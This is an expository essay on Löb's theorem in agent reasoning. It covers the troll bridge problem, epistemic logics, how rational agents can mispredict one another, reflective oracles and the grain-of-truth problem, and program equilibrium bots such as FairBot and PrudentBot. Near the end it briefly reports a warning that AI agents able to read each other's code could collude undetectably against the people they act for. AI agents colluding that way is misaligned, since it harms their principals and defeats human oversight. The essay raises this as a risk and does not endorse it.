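The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent uses PA and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. It can prove that staying is worth 0, so it crosses only if PA proves that crossing is worth 10. The agent has a built-in chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent won't cross, PA would also prove that crossing is worth 10, because anything follows from a false premise. The agent would then cross.

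Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The following argument works inside PA.

1. Suppose that PA proves B and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing is worth 10.
3. The payoff can't be both 10 and −10, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. But the agent does cross, and PA can confirm this by following the agent's search until it finds its proof. So PA is inconsistent.
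5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.

So PA proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B. The agent is then certain that crossing would blow up the bridge, so it doesn't cross. If PA is consistent, the troll would have let the agent cross safely.

Demski also gives a version of the argument for an agent that weighs probabilities. One would expect this agent to do better than a proof-based agent, which has some reason to stay because it can't prove that PA is consistent. An agent that weighs probabilities could treat inconsistency as a small risk, as in the two-register example. Demski's agent is certain of everything that PA proves. If it gives crossing a probability of 0, it crosses at once, which is its chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

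Suppose again that PA proves B and that the agent crosses. It was certain that crossing would be worth −10, so only the chicken rule can have made it cross, and the bridge blows up. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B. The agent therefore gives crossing an expected utility of −10 and stays. It would stay even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point, because it is certain of the explosion and so gives no weight to the gain of 10 from crossing safely.

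Exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts a random crossing as a dumb reason. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent with a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time and then find the Löbian argument and stop.

### Is the agent wrong to stay?

One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane. If it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent agent can do that, so the bridge would blow up. Demski agreed that the reasoning isn't obviously wrong, but compared it to a chess player who rejects a move by thinking, "I would have to be insane to play that, and if I were insane, I would play the rest of the game badly too." The player has to work out where the move leads before deciding whether it is insane. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because the player avoids the move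 for looking insane when it looks insane only because the player avoids it. The agent also reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent, which no action can do.

Stuart Armstrong objects, less convincingly, that the argument depends on details of the agent's code. Demski replies that one can adjust the troll to match those details. For example, if the agent crosses when the two actions are tied, the troll can treat a tie as a dumb reason too.

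Others doubt that the argument applies to agents with limited computing power. Such an agent can find only finitely many proofs, and the usual form of Löb's theorem is about theories with no such limit. Demski thinks the argument still applies if the agent respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds the one used in the argument. This is plausible but requires a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs.

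An agent that learns by trial and error and does no logical reasoning can cross the bridge if it starts optimistic enough. A troll could stop it by punishing every crossing that lacks a record of earlier successes, but then the agent would be right that crossing is bad. Only agents that reason logically become certain that crossing will set off the explosion, whatever they believed at first.

Demski attributes the problem to these agents treating their own actions as evidence. They add "I cross" to what they know and ask what else must then be true, including about their own reasoning. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* likewise argues that an agent shouldn't infer the value of an option from the fact that it chose it. But there is no generally accepted account of what it should do instead. The chicken rule protects the agent from spurious proofs like the one about the $10,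 which Demski considers much more common than trolls, but it also keeps the agent from crossing the bridge. Demski suggests that the answer may be a full theory of what would follow from actions the agent provably doesn't take, or that the troll may be too hard a test.

Eisenstat's model of an agent with a logical inductor avoids both problems. The agent's utility function gives the value of every sequence of actions, including those the agent never takes, so the agent can calculate what the other choice would have earned. It takes the $10 and learns to cross the bridge. But a fixed function from actions to payoffs can't account for the effects of someone predicting what the agent will do, so the model can't properly represent a world that contains other agents reasoning about this one.

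## Why can a rational agent be wrong about another rational agent?

Two agents that try to predict each other can both be perfectly rational and still be wrong about each other, for three reasons. An agent may be logically unable to rule out that the other has false beliefs. Even if it knows that the other is rational, it may not know which of several choices the other will make. And the agents it can learn to predict may not include any as capable as itself.

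### Reasoners who trust all their own beliefs

In 1986 the logician Raymond Smullyan turned Gödel's and Löb's theorems into stories about what a person can believe. On his island, knights make only true statements and knaves make only false ones. A native tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I'm a knight." The visitor reasons logically, is aware of her own beliefs, and believes that everything she believes is true. She can argue as follows:

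1. Suppose I come to believe that he's a knight. Then what he said is false, so he's a knave.
2. But everything I believe is true, so he's a knight. He can't be both, so I'll never believe that he's a knight.
3. That's what he said, so he's a knight.
4. I now believe that he's a knight. So what he said is false, and he's a knave.

She now believes a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, she ends up believing everything.

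A visitor who doesn't trust all her own beliefs gets no further than step 1. As long as she stays consistent, she never comes to believe that the native is a knight. His statement is therefore true and he is a knight, but she can't find this out.

The native could instead say, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then φ." This is the sentence L from the proof of Löb's theorem, with belief in place of proof. If the visitor's beliefs satisfy the three derivability conditions, then by the theorem she believes "if I believe φ, then φ" only when she already believes φ. Smullyan called such reasoners modest.

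Löb's theorem also makes some beliefs self-fulfilling. Suppose the visitor is convinced that a cure will work if she believes it will. By the theorem, she comes to believe that it will work, and it does work if she was right that believing in it is enough.

A modest reasoner must be equally modest about a copy of itself. If it knows that the copy has the same starting beliefs, evidence and rules, then "everything my copy believes is true" amounts to "everything I believe is true", and it can't believe either one and stay consistent. This caution may be reasonable, as the story of the thesis advisors suggested, but a reasoner can also be wrong about its copy. For example, a reasoner that believes exactly the theorems of PA with the extra axiom □⊥ is consistent if PA is, yet it believes that it and its copy both believe 0 = 1.

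### Can a better logic of knowledge help?

The standard logics of knowledge and belief don't make agents modest. Ahrenbach argues that this makes them unsuitable for agents that can form sentences like L. His argument against S5, described in the first section, also applies to S4, the logic that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka used for knowledge. In S4, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows that it knows it. The second property, called positive introspection, is the counterpart of D3.

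KD45, the usual logic of belief, allows false beliefs but not contradictory ones. One of its axioms implies that the agent doesn't believe ⊥ (a contradiction). The agent believes everything that the logic proves, so it also believes that it doesn't believe ⊥. By the counterpart of Gödel's second theorem, it then believes ⊥, contrary to the axiom.

Ahrenbach's remedy is to drop positive introspection from the logic. He also has to drop negative introspection, the principle that if agents don't know something, they know that they don't know it. Combined with the principle that whatever is known is true, it implies positive introspection. In his logic, an agent never believes something while also believing that it doesn't know it. He rejects a stronger rule, under which agents believe that they know everything they believe, because that would bring back positive introspection for belief.

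But he keeps two other principles: whatever an agent knows is true, and an agent knows everything that the logic proves. The logician Richard Montague had shown in 1963 that these two principles lead to a contradiction if the agent can form self-referring sentences. If Kφ means "the agent knows φ", and φ is a sentence equivalent to ¬Kφ, then Halbach's argument about Willard's theories applies, with knowledge in place of proof. The logic proves ¬Kφ and therefore φ, so the agent knows φ, which contradicts ¬Kφ.

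The visitor reasoned in the same way about the native, and no step uses positive introspection. Dropping that principle blocks the proof of Löb's theorem but not this shorter derivation of a contradiction. The argument applies to the knowledge half of Ahrenbach's logic but not to the belief half, which doesn't assume that beliefs are true. He gives a small model to show, correctly, that Löb's theorem doesn't follow from his axioms. But no model of those axioms can contain a sentence like φ, so he hasn't shown that the logic is safe for the agents he designed it for.

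One can defend the standard logics by pointing out that they contain no such sentences either. In ordinary epistemic logic, K works like the word "not", which forms a longer sentence when placed in front of a sentence. K isn't a predicate that applies to the codes of sentences, so the diagonal lemma doesn't supply a sentence φ equivalent to "φ is not known", and without such a sentence even S5 is consistent.

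This defence works for many uses, such as working out who knows which cards the other players hold. It fails for an agent that knows arithmetic and its own code, because such an agent can define "I can prove" as a property of codes, and the diagonal lemma then gives it sentences that refer to their own provability. That agent has to give up the general belief that whatever it knows is true. Ahrenbach considers dropping the principle that whatever is known is true, but thinks this would go against the whole history of Western philosophy. It is enough to drop the requirement that the agent know this principle about itself. Other people can still hold that everything the agent knows is true, just as they hold that everything PA proves is true.

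### Two rational people who miss each other

An agent can also be mistaken about another agent even without self-referring sentences. Suppose Ann and Bob can't contact each other and must each choose between a concert and a football match. If both go to the concert, Ann gets a payoff of 2 and Bob gets 1. If both go to the match, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 2. If they go to different places, both get 0.

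Ann goes to the concert because she is sure that Bob will go there, and Bob goes to the match because he is sure that Ann will go there. Both act rationally on their beliefs, but the beliefs are false, and both get a payoff of 0.

Two rational agents can be wrong about each other even if each is certain that the other is rational. Ann thinks that Bob will go to the concert because he expects to find her there, and that he expects this because he thinks she expects to find him there, and so on without end. Bob can reason the same way about the match. Both lines of reasoning describe only rational people, so Ann and Bob can each be rational, believe that the other is rational, believe that the other believes this, and so on at every level, and still be wrong about where the other will go.

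Ann and Bob can miss each other even if neither is certain where the other will go. Ann does best by going to the concert whenever she gives Bob at least a 1/3 chance of being there, and the same goes for Bob and the match. So if each thinks the other is equally likely to go to either place, Ann goes to the concert and Bob goes to the match.

In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce, working separately, asked what follows from rationality and common belief in it. For two players, they first delete every choice that isn't a best reply to any belief about the other player. They then delete every choice that isn't a best reply to any belief about the other player's remaining choices, and repeat this until there is nothing left to delete. The surviving choices are called rationalizable. In the prisoner's dilemma, only defection survives, because each player does better by defecting whatever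 the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In Ann and Bob's game, nothing is deleted. Common belief in rationality can rule out some beliefs about the other player, but it doesn't make the remaining ones correct.

A Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is a best reply to the others', requires more. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger (1995) showed that if two players each know the other's payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know what probabilities the other gives to each choice, then those two sets of probabilities form an equilibrium. With three or more players, the probabilities must be common knowledge, and the players' beliefs must also come from a common prior, so that they differ only because the players have different information.

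If Ann knew that Bob was rational and was certain she would go to the match, she would know that he was going to the match too, so she couldn't be certain that he was going to the concert. They therefore can't both make these mistakes when each knows the other's beliefs.

Even this knowledge doesn't guarantee that they meet. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that Bob will go to the match, Bob thinks there is a 2/3 chance that Ann will go to the concert, and each knows what the other thinks. Ann then expects a payoff of 2/3 from either place, and so does Bob. Their beliefs are in equilibrium, but each of them could go to either place. If they really chose with these probabilities, they would miss each other 5 times out of 9.

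Ann cannot infer what Bob thinks she will do from the rules of the game or from his rationality. She would have to learn it from an agreement, a custom or past experience.

### A belief that Ann can't have

Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler (2006) found that some beliefs about another person's beliefs are impossible. They say that Bob assumes something if he believes it and everything else he believes follows from it. His assumption is thus his strongest belief. Now consider this description:

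Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Suppose Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. She is aware of her own beliefs, and she thinks Bob assumes that she believes exactly this, so she thinks his assumption is right. Now suppose she doesn't believe that his assumption is wrong. She is aware of this too, and since she thinks Bob assumes the opposite, she thinks his assumption is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Ann can't believe that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong.

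This resembles the native's statement on Smullyan's island, but involves two people. It is a problem for game theorists who want a model that contains every belief the players could have about each other. Brandenburger and Keisler proved that no such model exists if the players can use the same logical language as the theorist who describes them. In any model where they can use that language, there is some statement that the players can think about but that one of them can't assume. A theorist therefore can't guarantee that Ann's picture of Bob is correct by building a model that contains every possible belief, though the theorem doesn't show that her picture is false in any particular game.

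### Players as machines

If Ann knew exactly how Bob makes decisions, she might not need to guess what he will do. Binmore (1988), in *Modeling Rational Players*, treated rational players as computing machines. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, describes this idea in terms of decision procedures, each of which receives a full description of the opponent's procedure and then picks an action. The ideal procedure would pick a best reply to every opponent in every game.

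No procedure can choose the best response to every opponent in matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins if the sides are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. If both players had such a procedure, the matcher would show whatever the mismatcher showed, and the mismatcher would show the opposite of whatever the matcher showed. No pair of choices satisfies both conditions, and procedures that looked for one by simulating each other would never finish. Choosing at random doesn't help, since an opponent could work out the odds and play against them.

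Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that programs can reply optimally if they face only a limited domain of games and opponents. For example, a program might face only solvable games and rational opponents, and the outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. But each domain of this kind needs its own program, and no program is rational on all of them. Nachbar points out that the domains have to contain a rule for choosing between equilibria. In Ann and Bob's game, the programs in one domain might go to the concert and those in another to the match. If a program from the first domain met one from the second, they would be no better off than Ann and Bob were.

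Nachbar and Zame's *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* shows that, in repeated games, some programs have no program as a best reply, so an agent may be unable to play a best reply even to an opponent it knows. Agents that read each other's code can still cooperate if they look for proofs about each other instead of calculating a best reply to every opponent, as the next section explains.

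### Learning from experience

People usually can't read their opponents' minds, but they may play the same opponent many times. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied two players who repeat a game forever. Each player starts with probabilities for the strategies the other might use, updates them by Bayes' rule after every round, and always does what seems best for the rest of the game. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player initially gives the other's actual strategy some positive probability, however small, the players learn to predict each other and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

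This initial probability, called a grain of truth, is enough because every bad prediction by a rival strategy is evidence for the true one. Even a strategy that starts with a probability of one in a million will eventually overtake its rivals if it keeps making better predictions.

Nachbar showed how hard it is to have a grain of truth. Suppose two people play matching pennies repeatedly, and each thinks the other will always show heads, always show tails, or toss a fair coin every round. If the other player were using one of these three strategies, each would soon find out which. But the best reply to these beliefs isn't one of the three. The matcher's simplest optimal plan is to show anything in the first round and then keep showing whatever the mismatcher showed first. The mismatcher's is to show anything in the first round and then keep showing the opposite of the matcher's first choice.

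Suppose both players show heads in the first round, and from then on the matcher shows heads and the mismatcher shows tails. The matcher loses every round after the first. Seeing one head followed only by tails rules out "always heads" and "always tails", so the matcher is certain that the opponent is tossing a coin, and it has no reason to play differently.

Putting more strategies on the list doesn't solve the problem. If the lists are reasonably even-handed, then for any strategy on the matcher's list that doesn't involve coin tosses, the mismatcher's list includes the strategy that beats it in every round. A matcher who could learn to predict that opponent would do better by switching strategies, so the original strategy can't have been the best one. Strategies with coin tosses don't help, because if one of them is a best reply, so is every strategy without coin tosses that it could end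 up playing. Nachbar proved that, in matching pennies and many other games, no beliefs let players learn to predict every strategy on such a list and also find a best reply on it. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003) extends the result to a larger class of games.

At the other extreme, if the list contained every possible strategy, nobody could learn to predict them all. For any rule that predicts the next move, there is an opponent who shows heads whenever the rule gives heads a chance of 50% or less, and tails otherwise. Against this opponent, the rule's probabilities are wrong by at least 50 percentage points in every round.

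Nachbar claims only that caution and rationality can't ensure that learning succeeds, not that it must fail. Two players who each already believe the other tosses a fair coin will predict each other well. But a matcher who gives even a small chance to both "always heads" and "always tails" no longer has a reason to toss a coin in every round. The players' beliefs would have to be in equilibrium before the game began, but learning was supposed to explain how beliefs reach equilibrium.

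In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2012, first appeared in 2001), Foster and Young proved a stronger result that doesn't depend on any list. In their example, the loser of each round of matching pennies buys the winner an ice cream cone, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which sides they showed. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

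If the matcher were sure to show heads, a mismatcher who could predict this would be sure to show tails. A matcher who could predict that would show tails too. So for both to predict well, at least one must choose at random. But a strictly rational player chooses at random only when both sides of the coin are worth exactly the same to them. Suppose the mismatcher thinks the matcher has a 12.7% chance of showing heads. For the mismatcher to be indifferent, 12.7% of the value of buying a cone plus 87.3% of the value of eating chips must equal 12.7% of the value of drinking a coke plus 87.3% of the value of buying a shake.

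There is no reason for anyone's tastes to balance so neatly. After any number of rounds, the players could have seen only finitely many histories, so they could have reached only finitely many predictions. If their tastes could be any real numbers within some range, the chance that they balance for any of these predictions is zero.

This simple argument is about players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead, and to any method of learning from each other's observed actions. For almost all preferences the players might have, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near an equilibrium. This holds even if the players have unlimited computing power. The result depends on strict rationality, so the argument wouldn't apply to players who were willing to toss a coin when two options were nearly equal.

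In a learning rule called fictitious play, each player assumes that the other chooses with fixed odds and estimates those odds from past rounds. In matching pennies, heads and tails each come up about half the time, so each player comes to believe that the other is tossing a coin. Typically neither is, but an outside observer might not notice the mistake. In some larger games, however, Nachbar notes that play follows cycles that are obvious to an observer but that the players never detect.

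### A large class with a grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer's result left open a question called the grain-of-truth problem. Is there a large class of strategies that contains a best strategy for any agent who knows that the others use strategies from the class, but not which ones? If so, rational agents could all consider each other's actual strategies possible.

It was easy to find small classes of strategies that contain a best reply to any belief about which of them the opponent is using. One such class, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, consists of the strategies that cooperate until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if the class also includes tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may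 be outside the class.

Ordinary programs have the same problem, because an agent that predicts every program in a class usually has to be more powerful than all of them. Leike and colleagues solved this problem with reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had introduced the year before.

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the oracle itself. A typical question is whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above 50%. The oracle must answer yes if it does, and no if the program outputs 0 with a probability above 50%. If neither probability is above 50%, the oracle may answer at random. This can happen when both are exactly 50%, or when the program may run forever without giving an output. Similar rules apply to other percentages.

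A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1, then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. The probability assignment P avoided a contradiction over the sentence W in a similar way, by leaving the exact value of P(W) vague.

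Agents can use the oracle to choose between two actions. An agent writes a program that outputs 1 with a probability above 50% exactly when the first action has the higher expected utility. It then asks the oracle whether the probability is above 50% and follows the answer. In matching pennies, a definite answer to either player would make the other's best reply definite too, and one of the answers would then be wrong. To be consistent, the oracle must answer both players at random, with equal odds. Each player's prediction of the other is then correct, and neither has to simulate the other.

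Leike and colleagues use a class that contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. These programs can be listed, so an agent can give each one a positive probability. An agent with such beliefs can use the oracle to find its best strategy, so that strategy is in the class too. When several of these agents face each other, each therefore gives a positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

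The 2016 paper focused on agents that don't know what game they are playing, and it didn't fully prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) supplied the missing proof. If the players know the game and a program can calculate its payoffs, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up showing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

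This is consistent with the earlier impossibility results, because the oracle class doesn't meet a condition of Nachbar's theorem. The theorem requires that, for every strategy with random choices, the class also contain a definite strategy that fits it. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that does the opposite of what the first program on the list would do in round 1, the opposite of what the second would do in round 2, and so on. Every definite strategy in the class is on the list, so each one disagrees with this strategy in some round.

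Foster and Young's theorem covers almost all payoffs, but programs can compute only a vanishingly small share of the real numbers. The oracle also has a freedom that their players lack, because it sets the predictions for the many programs on the list that never give an answer. This lets it adjust the players' beliefs enough to make two actions worth exactly the same.

### What the solution requires

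No ordinary program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers exactly, but some of these oracles are limit-computable. A program can keep revising its estimate of each answer so that the estimates approach the right value, though nobody can tell when they are close enough. Leike and colleagues describe such a program, which searches through partial tables of answers, extends a table as long as the answers remain consistent, and backtracks when they don't.

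A grain of truth also isn't enough for agents that have to find out what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies. The matcher keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the mismatcher always shows heads, so the matcher wins two rounds in three. Either could do better by changing strategy. Both maximise expected utility and gave the truth some probability from the start, but each also began with a strong belief that any departure from its routine would probably lead to a payoff of 0 forever. Neither takes the risk, so neither finds out that the belief is false.

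The remedy is to make the agents explore. In a method called Thompson sampling, an agent picks one of the possible worlds at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. Agents that do this no longer always do what they expect to be best, but if all of them do it, the probability that each one's strategy is nearly a best reply approaches 1.

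The hardest condition to meet is that all the players must consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this is difficult to justify, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of one culture or for parts of a single mind. The condition matters because many reflective oracles are possible. Ann and Bob would both go to the concert under one oracle and both go to the match under another. If Ann consults the first and Bob consults the second, they will miss each other again.

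## How can agents that read each other's code come to cooperate?

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player 1 point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so two rational players defect and get 1 each.

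Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that players who know each other to be rational should cooperate anyway. In J. V. Howard's version of the argument, the players are alike and face the same problem, so they will reach the same decision. They get 2 each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both defect, so both should cooperate. The argument is controversial, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. It also works only if the players know that they reason alike, which Ann and Bob had no way to check but programs that can read each other's code do.

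### Submitting a program instead of a choice

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changed the game so that each player submits a program. A computer gives each program the other's text, runs both, and plays the actions they output. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this new game, which means that neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same.

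One such program, later named CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. It can refer to its own text by the same trick that gives the diagonal lemma its self-referring sentences. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

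Tennenholtz extended the idea to other games. Each player has a lowest payoff that the others can hold that player down to, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some program equilibrium produces any combination of choices, including random ones, that gives every player at least this much. The programs carry out the combination if their texts match, and punish a player whose program differs. These outcomes can be unfair. One player might always cooperate while the other cooperates three times in four, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 2.25. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it.

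Cooperation that depends on identical texts is also easy to break. Adding a comment to one copy of CliqueBot makes both copies defect. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* that Howard and R. Preston McAfee each invented CliqueBot in the 1980s, Howard in BASIC and McAfee in the notation of mathematical logic. Their two versions would defect against each other. A program could carry a list of acceptable partners, but its author would have to think of every partner in advance.

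### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of program texts with a search for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. In the basic model, FairBot can find out whether such a proof exists, however long it is.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because PA can prove from CooperateBot's code that it will cooperate. FairBot defects against DefectBot, which always defects, provided PA is consistent. But when two FairBots play each other, each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and it isn't obvious that either search can succeed.

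Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Suppose two people write FairBots separately, perhaps in different programming languages. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves each of the following lines.

1. □B → A, from the first program's code.
2. □A → B, from the second program's code.
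3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 to 3.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove this. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised this kind of argument in the proof assistant Lean 4, with software that generates the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

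The same argument doesn't show that two FairBots defect, because a FairBot defects only when PA has no proof that its opponent cooperates, and a consistent PA can't prove that it has no proof of something. The result depends on which action needs a proof. If two programs each defect exactly when PA proves that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, then both defect, by the same five lines with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

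Barasz and his co-authors call an agent unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent does too, so it is unexploitable if PA is sound. No opponent can then get more than 2 against FairBot, so two FairBots are in program equilibrium.

### Claims that a proof makes true

The agent A1 couldn't approve its successor A0 because it couldn't prove "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". FairBot needs a sentence of the same form, "if PA proves that we both cooperate, then we both cooperate", and PA proves it easily.

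The difference is that with FairBots, a proof that both cooperate makes them cooperate. Each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so if PA proves that both cooperate, both find such a proof and cooperate. A0 also acts on proofs, but a proof that b is safe only makes A0 do b, and has no effect on whether b is safe. In the two-register example, a proof that 3 × 5 = 12 would lead A0 to write 3 and 5, but their product would still be 15.

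Löb's theorem restricts what A1 can prove about safety, because A1 can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true" only for claims it can already prove. But when a claim is about what the agents themselves will do, designers can write that implication into the agents' code, and the claim then follows by Löb's theorem. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) describes this as arranging for belief in a good outcome to imply the outcome.

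The method works just as well for bad outcomes. The programs that defect when they find a proof of defection bring about the result they should want to avoid, and the agent in the five-and-ten problem took the $5 for a similar reason. A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* uses the term "harmful fatalism" for letting belief in a bad outcome bring that outcome about. Cooperation between programs may also harm everyone else. Levine warns that AI agents able to read each other's code could collude against the people they act for, in ways that people can't detect.

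FairBot also assumes much less about its opponent than A1 would have to assume about A0. A1 has to conclude that what A0 has proved is true, whereas a FairBot playing against another FairBot only has to work out from its opponent's code what the opponent does after finding a certain proof.

The two FairBots can even use theories that contradict each other. Suppose one looks for proofs in PA plus the axiom □⊥, which says that PA is inconsistent, and the other in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. They still cooperate, because PA alone proves that both programs cooperate, and both theories include everything PA proves.

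A FairBot can be exploited if its theory is unsound. The FairBot whose theory includes the claim that PA is inconsistent would cooperate with a program that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, that program defects, so this FairBot gets a payoff of 0. People who submit a FairBot should therefore believe that its theory is sound, although the FairBot can't prove this and doesn't need to.

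### PrudentBot

FairBot gets only 2 from CooperateBot, when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues don't count this as decent behaviour, because many things in the world act like CooperateBot without being anyone to whom we owe cooperation. Suppose you have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and risk infecting your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates by not mutating, but nobody would infect their friends in return. If you cared about CooperateBot's welfare, your payoffs would be different and the game might not be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

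Their improved agent, PrudentBot, cooperates with an opponent exactly when both of these hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 here means PA with the single extra axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA+1 is weaker than the earlier T+1, which had the whole soundness schema for T.

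CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes because it defects against DefectBot unless PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it could also prove that DefectBot cooperates only if it were inconsistent. PA+1 can prove that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove on its own. PrudentBot passes the test for the same reason. If the second test used PA instead of PA+1, PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

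PrudentBot thus assumes slightly more about its opponent than FairBot does, namely that an opponent searching for proofs in PA won't find a false proof that DefectBot cooperates. An agent with a stronger theory can place similar trust in a successor with a weaker one. But two PrudentBots can trust each other in this way without either needing a weaker theory. A PrudentBot defects if its first test fails, so proving that it defects against DefectBot only requires considering its search in PA.

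The choice of theories can still prevent cooperation. Suppose a version of PrudentBot uses PA+1 for the first test and PA+2 for the second. Proving that this version defects against DefectBot requires the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 can't prove. The ordinary PrudentBot, whose second test uses PA+1, therefore defects against the new version, which defects in return. *Comparing Payor & Löb* describes this sort of sensitivity as a serious weakness, since people who trust both theories would hardly care which one an agent used. Using a much stronger theory for the second test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents but doesn't remove the problem.

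### Working out a match level by level

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. A modal agent's choice depends only on what is provable about its opponent's actions, either towards the agent itself or towards simpler modal agents such as DefectBot. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it can treat two programs differently even when they provably always act alike.

We can work out any match between modal agents without searching for proofs. The method uses levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with two rules:

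- At level n, □φ counts as true if φ is true at every level below n.
- At level n, "PA+1 proves φ" counts as true if φ is true at every level from 1 to n − 1.

There are no levels below 0, so every claim of provability is true at level 0, as it would be if PA were inconsistent. The second rule skips level 0 because PA+1 assumes that PA is consistent. Each agent's choice at a level depends only on lower levels, so we can fill in a table from the top down. C stands for "cooperates" and D for "defects".

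| Level | FairBot towards DefectBot | FairBot towards PrudentBot | PrudentBot towards FairBot | PrudentBot towards CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C | C |
| 1 | D | C | C | C |
| 2 | D | C | C | D |
| 3 and above | D | C | C | D |

At level 2, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot because FairBot passes both of its tests. FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot at levels 0 and 1, as the first test requires, and defects against DefectBot at level 1, as the second requires. If the second test used PA, it would also cover level 0, where FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot would then defect against FairBot from level 1 on, and FairBot would defect against PrudentBot from level 2 on.

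Each agent's choice eventually stops changing as the level rises, because its definition contains finitely many claims of provability and each can change only once, from true to false. If a statement fails at one level, the claim that it is provable is false at every higher level. The final entry in each column is what the agent actually does, assuming that PA, PA+1 and the other theories in the series are consistent. The table also shows which theory can prove that choice. PA proves a choice that is the same at every level, such as the cooperation between FairBot and PrudentBot. PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot starts at level 2, so proving it requires PA+2.

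The method works because these levels give the right answers for the modal logic that, as Solovay showed, captures what PA proves about its own provability. *A primer on provability logic* explains that a computer can decide whether any formula is a theorem of this logic, although long formulas may take an impractical amount of time. Barasz and Herreshoff wrote a program that works out matches between modal agents. LaVictoire writes in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the forum post that announced the paper, that the researchers found PrudentBot only after they had this program. Their best earlier agent, Masquerade, didn't cooperate with FairBot.

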